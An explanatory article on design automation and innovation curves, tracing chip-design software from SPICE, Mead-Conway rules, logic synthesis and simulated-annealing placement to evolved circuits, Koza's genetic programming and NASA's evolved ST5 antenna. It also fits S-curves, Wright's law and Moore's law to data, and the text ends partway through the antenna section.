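# Automated design and the pace of innovation, from chip-design software to evolved hardware

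## What are design automation and innovation curves?

Design automation is the use of software to do design work that people used to do by hand. It is most advanced in electronics, where engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a description of what a chip should do into a layout that a factory can manufacture, and then to check the result. Innovation curves are simple formulas that economists and engineers fit to a technology's past cost or performance to try to predict how it will change. Both subjects bear on whether design software makes technology improve faster or takes it in directions it would not otherwise have gone.

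### Specifications, modules and abstraction

A design begins with a specification, which states what the finished thing must do and the limits on its size, speed, power and cost. The design space is the set of everything that someone could build from the available parts, and designing means picking a member of that set that meets the specification. Design spaces are enormous. A circuit of 100 parts, each of which can be any of 16 types, allows 16^100 combinations, a number with 121 digits, without counting the choices of wiring.

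Nobody can search such a space one design at a time. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, describe the usual solution as "Divide and Conquer", in which engineers split the system into modules and work on each one separately. This works only if the modules have little effect on one another, so engineers work to limit how they interact. For example, someone designing a radio's power supply should not have to think about its loudspeaker.

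The other half of the method is abstraction, or working with a simplified model that leaves out whatever the task does not need. Engineers design digital chips using several such models, each built on the one below. At the lowest level, they treat the transistor as a switch, in which a voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. In the MIT lecture course *Circuits and Electronics*, Agarwal (2007) compares switches to taps on a water pipe. Two taps in a row let water through only if both are open, and two side by side let it through if either is. Transistors in these two arrangements make logic gates, small circuits that take in signals representing 1 or 0 and put out another. A NAND gate, for instance, puts out 0 only when both its inputs are 1.

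Real voltages vary continuously, so designers count anything above one threshold as 1 and anything below a lower threshold as 0. Every gate must output voltages that register correctly at the next gate. Agarwal presents these rules as constraints that engineers impose on themselves. The rules let them think in 1s and 0s instead of voltages. Without that simplification, a processor of 20 million gates (Agarwal's figure for the Pentium 4) would be unmanageable.

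Engineers simplify time in a similar way. After its inputs change, a gate needs a moment to settle, and its voltage passes through the forbidden middle range as it does so. Most digital circuits therefore have a clock, a signal that alternates between high and low at a steady rate. Each part of the circuit passes on its result only at a tick, by which time the gates have settled. The drawback, as Thompson, Harvey and Husbands point out, is that a transistor can be treated as an on/off switch only because the designer suppresses the rest of its behaviour.

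As chips grew, designers moved to more abstract descriptions, and at each step software took over the lower-level work. Kastner, Matai and Neuendorffer (2018), in *Parallel Programming for FPGAs*, trace this change from specifying every transistor by hand, to describing registers (small stores of bits) and the operations between them, to writing something close to an ordinary C program.

Each layer also rules designs out. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesize that conventional methods work within constrained regions of the space of circuits and never consider most of it. The number of possible circuits makes this hard to dispute, but the rest of the space may not contain anything worth having, since most of it presumably consists of circuits that do nothing useful.

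### Searching with a genetic algorithm

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the user sets after manufacture by loading a string of configuration bits. Most other chips have circuits fixed at the factory. An FPGA contains small logic blocks and a network of wires connected by switches. A block is typically a lookup table, a tiny memory that holds the right output for every combination of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, so four bits define the block's function, and there are 16 possible functions. The bits 0001 make it an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The bits 0110 make it an XOR gate, whose output is 1 when the inputs differ. Other configuration bits open and close the switches between the wires.

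An FPGA usually keeps its configuration in memory that goes blank without power, so the whole file has to load again at every start, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on hardware reverse engineering. The survey adds that manufacturers rarely disclose which bit controls which component. Kastner and colleagues report that a large FPGA has more than a billion configuration bits, so the number of possible bit patterns is more than 300 million digits long.

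Reconfigurable chips suit computer searches for circuits because every design is already a string of bits and can be tested by transferring a file instead of manufacturing a chip.

A genetic algorithm is one way to carry out the search. It keeps a population of candidate designs, scores them with a formula called the fitness function, and breeds the better ones with random changes. Suppose the goal is an XOR gate and each candidate is a string of four bits. A simple fitness function counts how many bits match the correct string, 0110. The strings 0100 and 0010 score three each, and 0001 scores one. The algorithm then selects, giving higher scorers more offspring. Next it recombines, building each child from pieces of two parents. For example, the first half of 0100 and the second half of 0010 make 0110, which scores four. Finally it mutates, flipping a few bits at random. Flipping the third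 bit of 0100 would also have produced 0110. The children enter the population and the process repeats.

Nobody needs an algorithm to search 16 designs, but the same loop also runs on strings of thousands of bits, where the different roles of its steps start to matter. Mutation introduces new variations. Thompson and colleagues explain that recombination can combine two beneficial mutations from separate lines of descent, and can also produce a child without a parent's harmful one. Too much mutation scatters the population and loses earlier improvements. Even a well-tuned run may miss the best design in the space, and Thompson and colleagues describe genetic algorithms as far stronger than random search but too weak to prove that they have found it.

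The results of evolutionary design depend heavily on the fitness function, because selection favors only what the score measures. In *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources*, Thompson (1995) evolved simulated logic gates to produce a steady 1 kHz square wave, scoring each circuit as one divided by its average timing error. An engineer would assume that the circuit should also work on a warm day. A genetic algorithm makes no such assumption, so candidates have to be tested warm if that matters. Thompson suggests varying a chip's temperature or supply voltage during the run, largely for this reason.

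In extrinsic evolution, the computer scores each candidate design in a simulation, and only the final design goes onto a real chip. In intrinsic evolution, every candidate goes onto real hardware, and its score is a measurement of what that hardware did. Thompson credits both terms to the researcher Hugo de Garis.

Simulation suits hardware that can be reconfigured only a few times. But evolution in simulation can use only the behaviour that the programmers included, and Thompson and colleagues judged that simulating the physics in detail often took too much computation to be practical. Evolution on a real chip, called intrinsic evolution, can use all of the chip's physics, including the brief glitches and the leakage of signals between neighbouring wires that designers try to prevent. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, reported the first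 intrinsic evolution of an FPGA configuration. No two chips are physically identical, however, so a circuit that relies on one chip's peculiarities may fail on another of the same model.

### Three innovation curves

Forecasters mostly use three kinds of curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, identifies them as S-curves, exponential laws and experience curves.

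An S-curve is the pattern in which a technology improves slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it nears a limit. The usual formula for it is the logistic function:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

Here N(t) is the level of performance at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and τ is the midpoint, when performance reaches half of K. Performance takes about 4.4/r to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, or about five and a half years when r = 0.8 per year. The same formula describes other kinds of growth. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) mentions epidemics and the replacement of one technology by another.

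Far below its ceiling, the curve is almost exactly K·e^(−rτ)·e^(rt), which is exponential growth. K and τ appear only in the constant K·e^(−rτ), so forecasters can use early data to estimate the growth rate r but can learn almost nothing from it about the ceiling K.

The experience curve has total output on its horizontal axis, where the S-curve has time. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 from a study of aeroplane manufacture:

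c(x) = c₁ · x^(−b)

In this formula, x is the number of units made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), whatever the value of x. With b = 0.32 that factor is 0.80, so each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by about 20%. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in cumulative output, reduce the unit cost to about 11% of its starting value. Each doubling takes longer than the last unless the rate of production keeps growing.

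Moore's law is the best-known exponential curve. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. The number of components after time t is N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T), where N₀ is the starting number and T is the doubling time. Economists also use the name for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year.

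Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several rivals on the cost records of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. From each past year, they forecast costs in later years and measured the error. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. The economist Devendra Sahal had shown decades earlier that if total output grows exponentially, x = e^(gt), Wright's formula becomes c = c₁ · e^(−bgt), an exponential fall with time, as in Moore's law. Output grew roughly exponentially in nearly all of the 62 records, so the data could hardly separate the two laws.

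The two curves still have different policy implications. A government can lower a price by buying more if producers learn to cut costs by making more, but not if progress depends only on time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, add that causation may also run the other way, since a lower price tends to raise demand and therefore output. A good fit to either curve doesn't show how much of the improvement came from research, larger factories or better design tools.

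Moore's law may be a series of S-curves. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) measured transistors per square millimetre, because a chip can also gain transistors by being larger. They took the densest product of each year from Fairchild and then Intel, from 1959 to 2013, and found six waves. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years, then barely changed for three years or more. A sum of six logistic curves fitted the data better than an exponential with one change in growth rate, even after a statistical penalty for its extra parameters. But the six curves have eighteen parameters, fitted to at most 55 yearly points from one line of companies, so the stop-and-go pattern deserves more trust than the exact number of waves.

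*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts how the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil draws a larger conclusion from the same idea. He accepts that each technology levels off but argues that a "cascade of S-curves" adds up to unending exponential growth. Burg and Ausubel instead extrapolate to one or perhaps two more waves and then saturation, though they call this speculative. The formula can't settle the disagreement, because a sum of S-curves keeps rising only as long as people keep finding new ones.

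### What it would mean to disrupt a curve

People who say that automated design will disrupt innovation can mean at least three things, which the logistic formula helps to distinguish. The first is faster progress along the existing curve, where r rises but the ceiling, K, stays the same. Software that lays out the same circuit in a day instead of a month would have this effect, and the technology would reach its limit sooner. The second is a higher K, which would happen if a search outside the engineers' usual region of the design space found circuits that got more out of the same transistors. The third is a new curve, which adds another term to the sum, as when a new kind of device begins its own slow climb while the old kind is levelling off.

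Faster progress on an experience curve could mean that cumulative output doubles more often, or that each doubling cuts unit cost by a larger percentage (a larger b).

While a technology is far below its limit, the data look the same whether the limit is higher or growth started earlier. An observer can measure a faster pace within a few years, but may have to wait until growth slows to learn whether the limit has moved. The choice of measure matters as much. Burg and Ausubel link their waves mostly to ways of making transistors, such as the planar process of 1959, the silicon gate, and printing with deep-ultraviolet light. Better design software might barely change transistor density, and instead shorten the time it takes to design a chip or increase what a given number of transistors can do.

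## How did software come to draw the detail of a chip?

When Gordon Moore described the yearly doubling of components in 1965, he also worried that engineers might not be able to design chips fast enough to keep up. Intel, which he later co-founded, ran into this problem. Its processors grew from 2,300 transistors in 1971 to 3.1 million in 1993, and it could not hire designers nearly that fast. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) recounts how the company repeatedly turned to software for whichever design task had become the most laborious. All four authors worked on Intel's chips or design tools, and they warn that their account may contain errors of memory.

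In the 1970s, Intel's engineers designed circuits transistor by transistor, mostly with pencil and paper. Draftsmen then drew every transistor and wire as polygons. The drawings had become too much to manage on paper, so computers stored and checked the polygons, but people still decided where each one went.

### Simulating a circuit before building it

Engineers also had SPICE (Simulation Program with Integrated Circuit Emphasis), a program that could predict how a small circuit would behave. It grew out of a class project at the University of California, Berkeley, and Donald Pederson, a professor there, announced it at a conference in April 1973. *The Life of SPICE* (Nagel, 2004) attributes the program's spread mainly to Berkeley's decision to give it away. Students learned on it, took jobs in industry and wrote back for a copy.

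The user gives SPICE a list of components and their connections, and the program calculates the voltage at every junction over time, using the rule that the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. A transistor's current follows a curve as its voltages change, so the program guesses the voltages, replaces each curve with a straight line that touches it at the guess, and solves the equations. It repeats this until the answer stops changing, then moves forward a short step in time.

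A capacitor C charging from a 1-volt supply through a resistor R shows how a time step works. The current through the resistor, (1 − v)/R, must equal the current into the capacitor, C·dv/dt. The simplest of the methods that SPICE's family of programs relies on treats dv/dt as the change in v divided by the step h, and uses the currents at the end of the step:

v_new = (v_old + h/RC) / (1 + h/RC)

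If the capacitor starts empty and h is a tenth of RC, the formula gives 0.091 volts after one step, while the exact answer is 0.095. Smaller steps reduce the error but require more computation.

The early program could handle about 25 transistors on Berkeley's mainframe. Intel's version could handle a few hundred, but the company's 8086 processor, released in 1978, had 29,000. SPICE could therefore check part of a processor but not the whole, and it only tested circuits that an engineer had already designed.

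### Layout rules that fit on two pages

Every chip factory has rules about how narrow a wire can be and how close it can come to its neighbours. In the 1970s these rules often filled 40 pages and differed for each manufacturing process. *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* (Conway, 2012) describes designers using odd angles and curves to squeeze features together. VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, meaning chips with very many transistors.

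Lynn Conway, then at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, was working with Carver Mead of Caltech on a method that computer designers could learn without becoming factory experts. In 1977 she replaced the fixed lengths in the design rules with multiples of a single unit, λ, and the new rules fitted on two pages. She set λ at half the largest of a process's minimum widths, gaps and overlaps. A metal wire had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ from the next. A wire drawn 3λ wide measured 9 micrometres in a process where λ was 3 micrometres. When a better process reduced λ to 2.5 micrometres, the same drawing produced a wire 7.5 micrometres wide.

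A rule simple enough to cover every case wastes some space. Conway answered that, under Moore's law, a designer would do better to finish early and move on to the next process than to spend months saving space on the current one. This makes most sense for prototypes. A company that sells millions of copies of a chip has more reason to care about its area.

The rules also separated designing a chip from making it. In autumn 1979 students at 12 universities sent their designs to Xerox over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The organizers combined 82 designs by 124 people, had a laboratory at Hewlett-Packard make the chips, and shipped them 29 days after the deadline. Mead and Conway's textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, is dated 1980, but those students had it in time for the course. Within two years 120 universities were teaching from it.

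The simplification helped programmers as well. Software can generate and check rectangles on a whole-number grid far more easily than shapes with arbitrary angles.

### From a line of text to logic gates

Designers next needed a way to describe a chip without drawing it. Intel had tried simulating gates in the mid-1970s, but the 8086 used transistor arrangements that no standard gate matched, and the simulator gave its users too many timing warnings. Engineers then wrote ordinary programs that imitated the chip's behaviour. They wrote the program for a 1978 chip from finished circuit drawings, but for the 80286 processor, which came out in 1982, they wrote the program first and then translated it into circuits by hand.

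The chip's strict clock let the program compute only the settled values at each tick, while another engineer separately checked that the clock was slow enough for them to settle. IBM adopted the same division of labour for its 3081 mainframe. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) reports that simulating the 3081 this way exposed 84% of the logic errors before anyone built hardware. It also reports that calculating one result per clock cycle ran 10 to 100 times faster than following every signal change.

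General-purpose programming languages were too loose for software to turn into circuits, so companies wrote hardware description languages. The best known, Verilog, dates from 1984. By 2018 about 80% of chip design teams used it or its descendant SystemVerilog, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Verilog HDL And Its Ancestors And Descendants*. In Verilog a one-bit adder takes one line:

`assign {carry, sum} = a + b + c;`

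The inputs a, b and c are single bits, so their total is between 0 and 3, which takes two bits to write. The left-hand bit goes to carry and the right-hand bit to sum. In a larger adder, c would be the carry from the column to the right.

Logic synthesis is the software step that turns such a line into gates. Rudell, in *Tutorial*, a 1996 paper from the design-software company Synopsys, describes how it works. The software starts by translating the text into basic logic. If ab means "a and b", + means "or", and a′ means "not a", the adder becomes:

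sum = a′b′c + a′bc′ + ab′c′ + abc
carry = ab + ac + bc

These formulas mention inputs 18 times, and more mentions generally mean more transistors. The software therefore looks for a piece that it can compute once and use in several places. Here that piece is x = ab′ + a′b, the XOR of a and b:

sum = xc′ + x′c
carry = ab + xc

The count, including the formula for x, is now 12. Ordinary algebra would give ab + (a + b)c for the carry, but the new formula has x in place of a + b. This changes the bracket only when a and b are both 1, and then the term ab already makes the carry 1. Rudell remarks that programs using this kind of reasoning sometimes make changes that are "nonobvious (at least to a designer)".

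The last stage, technology mapping, replaces these generic gates with real ones from a library of standard cells, which are small circuits that someone has already drawn and timed. The cells all have the same height, so they fit together in rows. A common method rewrites the logic using only two-input NAND gates (the adder needs nine) and then looks for the best way to cover the NAND gates with cells from the library. Nine NAND cells would take 36 transistors. Two XOR cells and three NAND cells would also work, and many libraries have a complete adder cell, which takes 28 transistors in a common design. The engineer sets the required speed, and the software looks for the smallest circuit that meets it.

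In 1988 Synopsys announced Design Compiler, which became almost a synonym for logic synthesis. At first, engineers needed skill to write text that such tools could handle, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. By Rudell's figures, a single run dealt with about 1,000 gates in 1985 and 10,000 in 1995.

Standard cells met resistance. In Intel's older chips, a gate worked only if its transistors had the right relative sizes, so engineers could gain a lot by sizing each one by hand. CMOS, the type of circuit Intel adopted for the 80386 (1985), pairs two kinds of transistor and gives clean output voltages whatever their sizes, so a ready-made gate loses much less compared with a hand-sized one. Even so, every project at Intel wanted its own cells, and Gelsinger and colleagues call the common library "one of the more difficult and political assignments" in the company.

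### Placing the cells by simulated annealing

Synthesis produces a netlist, a list of cells and the signals that connect them, but it doesn't give the cells positions. Suppose the library has no adder cell and the software has chosen the version with five cells:

| Cell | Type | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | XOR | a, b | x |
| X2 | XOR | x, c | sum |
| N1 | NAND | a, b | p |
| N2 | NAND | x, c | q |
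| N3 | NAND | p, q | carry |

If the cells sit in a row, one unit apart, each signal needs a wire that reaches from the leftmost cell that uses it to the rightmost, ignoring connections to the rest of the chip. In the order of the table, a, b, c and p each need 2 units of wire, x needs 3 and q needs 1, for a total of 12. The order N3, N1, X1, N2, X2 needs only 9, the least of any of the 120 possible orders.

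Trying every arrangement of chips becomes impossible as their number grows. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, placed 98 chips on a 100-site ceramic module from the IBM 3081, which allows more than 10^157 arrangements. The obvious method, repeatedly swapping two chips and keeping the swap only if it shortens the wiring, tends to get stuck. If two groups of chips are each neatly packed but in the wrong places, moving them means breaking them up first, and the early swaps all make the wiring longer.

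The three IBM physicists borrowed a solution from metals and crystals. A melt that cools slowly settles into an orderly crystal, while one that cools suddenly freezes with many defects. In simulated annealing, the cost of a design plays the part of the material's energy, and a number T plays the part of temperature. The program proposes a random change and works out ΔE, the change in cost. It always accepts a change that lowers the cost or leaves it the same. It accepts a worse one with probability

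P = exp(−ΔE/T)

To accept a change with probability P, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and makes the change if the number is below P. For a swap that adds 5 units of wire, P is exp(−0.5), or 61%, when T = 10. At T = 5 it is 37%, and at T = 1 it is exp(−5), which is under 1%. So the program accepts almost any change at first, but becomes less likely to accept changes that add wire as T falls. Unlike a genetic algorithm, it keeps only one design at a time.

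Someone has to choose how fast to cool. In one experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues started at T = 10 and multiplied T by 0.9 at each stage, which brings it below 1 after 22 stages. They stayed at each temperature until the program had accepted an average of ten moves per gate or tried 100 per gate, and stopped when it accepted too few moves at three temperatures in a row.

That experiment split a processor of about 5,000 gates between two chips. It scored each split by the number of connections leaving each chip, with a penalty for unevenness. A random split needed about 3,000 pins on each chip. Accepting only improvements reduced this to about 700, and several attempts gave similar results. Annealing reduced it to 353 pins on one chip and 321 on the other. Since both methods used the same scoring and the same moves, the difference must come from annealing's acceptance of some moves that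 worsened the score.

The program tried to minimize the sum of two numbers for the 98 chips. The first was an estimate of total wire length, made by counting the signals that crossed each boundary between neighbouring rows and columns. The second was a penalty for crowding, equal to the square of any excess over a set number of crossings at each boundary. At T = 10,000 the original arrangement had given way to one that looked random. By T = 1,250 chips with related functions had gathered together again, but in different parts of the module, and as T fell towards zero the program refined the details. It tried 250,000 swaps in 12 minutes on an IBM mainframe. The result had about 10% less estimated wire than the engineers' layout, and its worst crowding was about 30% lower.

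The new layout might not have made a faster computer, because the cost function didn't include timing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought the engineers had probably crowded the centre on purpose, to keep the chips with the tightest timing close to the others.

*The TimberWolf Placement and Routing Package* (Sechen and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 1985) adapted annealing to standard cells. Cells vary in width, so swapping two of them can make one overlap its neighbour. TimberWolf allowed overlaps but added a penalty that removed them by the end of a run. It estimated each wire's length as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the points the wire had to connect, and it limited moves to shorter distances as the temperature T fell. A 2,700-cell circuit took 75 million attempted moves and nearly six and a half hours on an IBM 3081.

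TimberWolf's chips were 15% to 57% smaller than those from an existing placement program. Compared with layout by hand, it saved only 6% of the area on a circuit from Hughes Aircraft and 10% on one from Intel. On a 1,500-cell circuit, a team at American Microsystems gave up after about four months because it was out of time and its layout was heading for 10% more area than TimberWolf's. TimberWolf had placed the circuit in 20 hours on a VAX minicomputer. These are only a few circuits, but they suggest that the bigger gain over hand layout was in time. Estimated wire length remained a standard score for placement, including in the machine-learning programs of the 2020s.

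### Routing the wires and checking the timing

Routing software then draws the wires. It usually first plans roughly which regions each wire will pass through, then works out exact paths. Horizontal wires often run on one metal layer and vertical wires on another, so each bend needs a connection between layers. To spread wires out, Kirkpatrick and colleagues squared the number of wires on each link of a grid and looked for routes that kept the sum of the squares low. Four wires score 2² + 2² = 8 if they divide evenly between two links, and 16 if they all take the same one. On the 98-chip module, annealing left 105 wires on the busiest horizontal link, compared with 173 when routes were picked at random.

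Software can now also check whether every signal arrives in time. Suppose an XOR cell takes 2 units of time and a NAND cell takes 1. The adder's slowest path to carry runs through X1, N2 and N3, so it takes 4 units plus the delay in the wires. If the clock allows only 3, the carry will sometimes be wrong. Static timing analysis adds up these delays for every path without simulating the circuit. Intel's engineers didn't have it for the 80286, and found most of the slow paths only once they had working chips. They slowed the clock until the chip worked, sped it up again, and lengthened individual pulses (the 49th, for example) to find which operation needed more time. Other companies that made the 80286 under licence were soon selling faster versions, which embarrassed Intel into writing a timing program.

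The polygons that go to the factory are the shapes someone drew for each cell, placed at that cell's position, plus the router's wires, so nobody has drawn the adder itself.

### What the engineers kept

Intel used this whole sequence on the 80486, a processor of 1.2 million transistors that a team of about 100 people designed for release in 1989. These first fully automatic layouts covered only the control logic, the irregular circuitry that decides what the rest of the chip should do and is tedious to lay out. Engineers still laid out the speed-critical datapath, where the arithmetic happens, by hand, because it was regular enough that they could reuse careful work on one part many times.

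Gelsinger and colleagues recall designers who resented losing control of the detail. To use the new tools, they had to accept a common cell library, a fixed clocking scheme and a language that ruled out some of their favourite tricks. Those restrictions also kept the result readable. An engineer probably couldn't say why the software put a particular NAND gate where it did. But Verilog designers usually decide where the registers go, and synthesis fills in the logic between them. So if a register holds the wrong value at some clock tick, an engineer can trace it back to a few lines of Verilog.

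Designers keep modules separate for a similar reason. In Rudell's example, software simplifies one module by relying on how its neighbour happens to behave. If an engineer later fixes a bug in the neighbour, the simplified module may stop working. Designers therefore often forbid such shortcuts and accept a slightly larger circuit so that they can replace one part without redoing the others.

Many engineers expected to move up another level, describing whole systems and leaving the registers to software. Semiconductor Engineering's *Does System Design Still Need Abstraction?* recalls a 2003 conference talk that made this step look inevitable, and reports that it still hadn't happened 15 years later. Intel's processor designers also kept writing at the level of registers. They had to decide what to test too, and simulating the design took more than 80% of their computing resources.

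Synthesis software can choose whether to build the adder from five small cells or one large one, and placement software can choose where the cells go. An engineer has already decided that the chip needs an adder, which registers feed it, and how soon the carry must arrive.

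## How does simulated evolution invent circuits and antennas?

Logic synthesis starts from a formula written by an engineer, such as one stating that the sum and carry equal a + b + c, and the software only has to find good gates for it. Many design problems have no such formula. An engineer may know exactly which frequencies a filter should block, or which directions an antenna should cover, without knowing what parts it needs or how to connect them. In the 1990s several research groups began using artificial evolution to find the parts and connections, mostly using a simulator to score the candidates.

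### The first evolved hardware

In 1991 Hugo de Garis, then working in Japan, proposed using a genetic algorithm to search for the configuration of a programmable chip, an idea that became known as evolvable hardware. Two years later Tetsuya Higuchi of Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory and his colleagues, including de Garis, published an early experiment. They evolved the configuration bits of a small programmable logic chip until it worked as a multiplexer, a circuit that uses some inputs to choose which of the others to pass on. They scored candidate configurations in simulation.

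The multiplexer had four data inputs and two inputs that selected among them, which makes 64 combinations of 1s and 0s. A computer can try all 64 and count how many the circuit gets right. Engineers already knew how to build multiplexers, so the experiment only tested the search method.

Analog circuits, in which voltages vary continuously, were a more useful target. Terry, Marcus and colleagues observe in *GPIC*, a 2005 paper from MIT, that analog design had been automated less than digital design. Its steps depend on one another, and engineers often adjusted old designs because they had no time to explore new ones.

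### Growing a circuit from one wire

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, developed genetic programming, a genetic algorithm in which each member of the population is a computer program instead of a string of bits. Each program is a tree, with instructions branching into the ones that follow them. To recombine two parents, the algorithm cuts a branch from one tree and grafts it onto the other. Trees can grow or shrink this way, so the search can change how many parts a design has.

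Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, explains how his group applied this to circuits from 1996 onward. Each program in the population is a set of instructions for building a circuit from a very simple one called the embryo, which often contains just one wire that the instructions can change. Some instructions turn a wire into a component, such as a capacitor or a transistor, and set its value. Others split a wire into two in a row or two side by side, or connect it to a distant point.

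Suppose the embryo is a wire from an input to an output. One instruction splits it into two wires in a row, with a junction between them. The next turns the wire on the input side into an inductor, a coil that resists rapid changes in current. Another connects the junction to ground through a new wire, and the last turns that wire into a capacitor, which lets rapid changes through. Slow signals now reach the output while fast ones mostly flow to ground, making the circuit a crude lowpass filter.

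The computer then converts the circuit into a netlist and passes it to SPICE, which can calculate the output at many frequencies. The fitness function adds up how far the output is from the target at each frequency.

Koza noticed that the best design in the first, random generation usually has very few working parts. In a run that evolved a lowpass filter, it had a single capacitor connected to ground. With a resistor R between the source and the capacitor C, such a circuit passes this fraction of the input voltage at frequency f:

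1 / √(1 + (f/f₀)²), where f₀ = 1/(2πRC)

If f₀ is 1,000 Hz, 71% of the voltage gets through at 1,000 Hz and 45% at 2,000 Hz. A circuit with this response is a poor filter, but it scores better than a plain wire and so has more offspring. A random circuit with two capacitors and two inductors would probably do worse, because all four parts need the right positions and matching values.

The best circuit at the end of the run was a ladder of seven rungs, each with one inductor and one capacitor. Far above the cutoff, each of these 14 parts halves the output whenever the frequency doubles, so together they divide it by 2^14, or about 16,000. George Campbell patented this ladder design in 1917, and Koza reports that the evolved circuit infringes the patent.

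### Old patents and a new one

Koza wanted a standard that didn't depend on whether computer scientists found a result impressive. He calls a result "human-competitive" if it meets any one of eight criteria. It can match or improve on a patented invention, or qualify for a patent itself. It can equal or beat a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new, or an entry in an archive run by recognized experts. It can equal or beat the latest in a series of improving human solutions to a problem, or a result that was considered an achievement when it was first discovered. It can be publishable as new science regardless of how it was produced, or solve a problem of indisputable difficulty. It can also hold its own in a regulated contest against people or programs written by people.

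Some of these criteria are much easier to meet than others. Matching Campbell's filter in 1996 qualifies, even though any engineer could have looked up the design by then. Reaching such a design without being given it is harder, and the ladder is good evidence that a program can do so.

By 2010 Koza had counted 76 human-competitive results from genetic programming, in fields from quantum computing to lens design. His own group produced 28 of them between 1987 and 2002, and 31 of the 76 involved patents. Besides Campbell's ladder, evolved designs matched filters patented by Otto Zobel in 1925 and Wilhelm Cauer in the 1930s, a 1953 transistor arrangement by Sidney Darlington, and a 1971 NAND circuit.

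When simulated evolution reproduces an old patented design, the researchers already knew the answer and may have chosen instructions that led towards it. Koza replies that the instructions came from each field's ordinary vocabulary, with no rules of thumb about good design. For circuits they were the usual components and ways of connecting them, and for lenses they were the rows of a standard lens table.

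His group also browsed recent patents for targets, in work reported in *Routine automated synthesis of five patented analog circuits using genetic programming* (Koza, Keane and Streeter, 2004). It evolved versions of six circuits patented in 2000 or 2001, including a voltage-to-current converter and a tunable filter, and only the filter infringed the patent. Of its versions of six patented lens systems, only one infringed, that of an eyepiece from 1940. In the other ten cases, the evolved design either used the inventor's principle in a structure that the patent didn't cover or solved the problem in a different way. Koza explains that a specification usually has many solutions, and the search isn't given the inventor's, so nothing steers it toward that one.

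The researchers took their problems from patents, though, so they already knew that each problem was worth solving and what a solution had to achieve. Koza also acknowledges that a fitness function usually leaves out some of what the inventor had in mind. An evolved circuit could meet every number in the specification and still be harder to manufacture than the patented one.

In 2005 the group received a patent of its own, U.S. 6,847,851, on controllers. A controller adjusts a machine to keep some quantity, such as a car's speed, at a chosen value. The most common type, the PID controller, works from the error e, the difference between the wanted value and the actual one:

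u = K · (e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫e dt + T_d · de/dt)

Here u is the signal that the controller sends to the machine. The three terms respond to the present error, its accumulated total, and how fast it is changing. Engineers have to choose K, Tᵢ and T_d for each machine, and since the 1940s many have used rules published by John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols. The patent covers evolved tuning rules that outperform the Ziegler-Nichols rules and a later set, as well as new controllers that don't have the PID form. It lists Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter as the inventors, although the program found the formulas.

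The run behind the patent took 28.8 days on 1,000 Pentium II computers. Koza lists the machines his group used over the years, with their speed in petacycles (10^15 ticks of a processor's clock) per day:

| Computer | Years | Petacycles per day | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 12 |
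| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 30 | 12 |

Koza argues that Moore's law drove the progress from toy problems to twentieth-century patents, then to recent patents and finally to new inventions. The number of results doesn't follow computing power very closely. The Alpha machine was seven times faster than the Parsytec and produced a sixth as many results, though over a shorter period. The increasing difficulty of the problems is better evidence for his claim, but his group was also improving its methods and choosing harder targets.

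### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission used three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kg, to test new technology and measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic field. Each satellite carried two antennas, one on top and one underneath.

The main requirement in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) concerned gain, which compares an antenna's signal in one direction with that of an ideal antenna sending the same power equally in all directions. Gain is measured in decibels, where 0 means equal strength, 3 means twice the power, and −5 means about a third. The ST5 antenna needed at least 0 decibels in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, the line pointing straight out from the satellite.

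It also had to absorb most of the power that reached it through its cable. Engineers measure the reflected power by the standing wave ratio s, the highest voltage along the cable divided by the lowest. The reflected share is ((s − 1)/(s + 1))². At the transmitting frequency of 8.47 GHz, s could be at most 1.2, or less than 1% reflected. At the receiving frequency of 7.21 GHz, it could be at most 1.5, or 4% reflected. The whole antenna had to weigh under 165 g and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm wide and 15 cm high.

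New Mexico State University's Physical Science Laboratory had the contract and designed a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound around a common axis. Lohn's team at NASA's Ames Research Center worked separately on an evolved design. They decided in advance that it would have four identical arms of bent wire, so the algorithm had to evolve only one.

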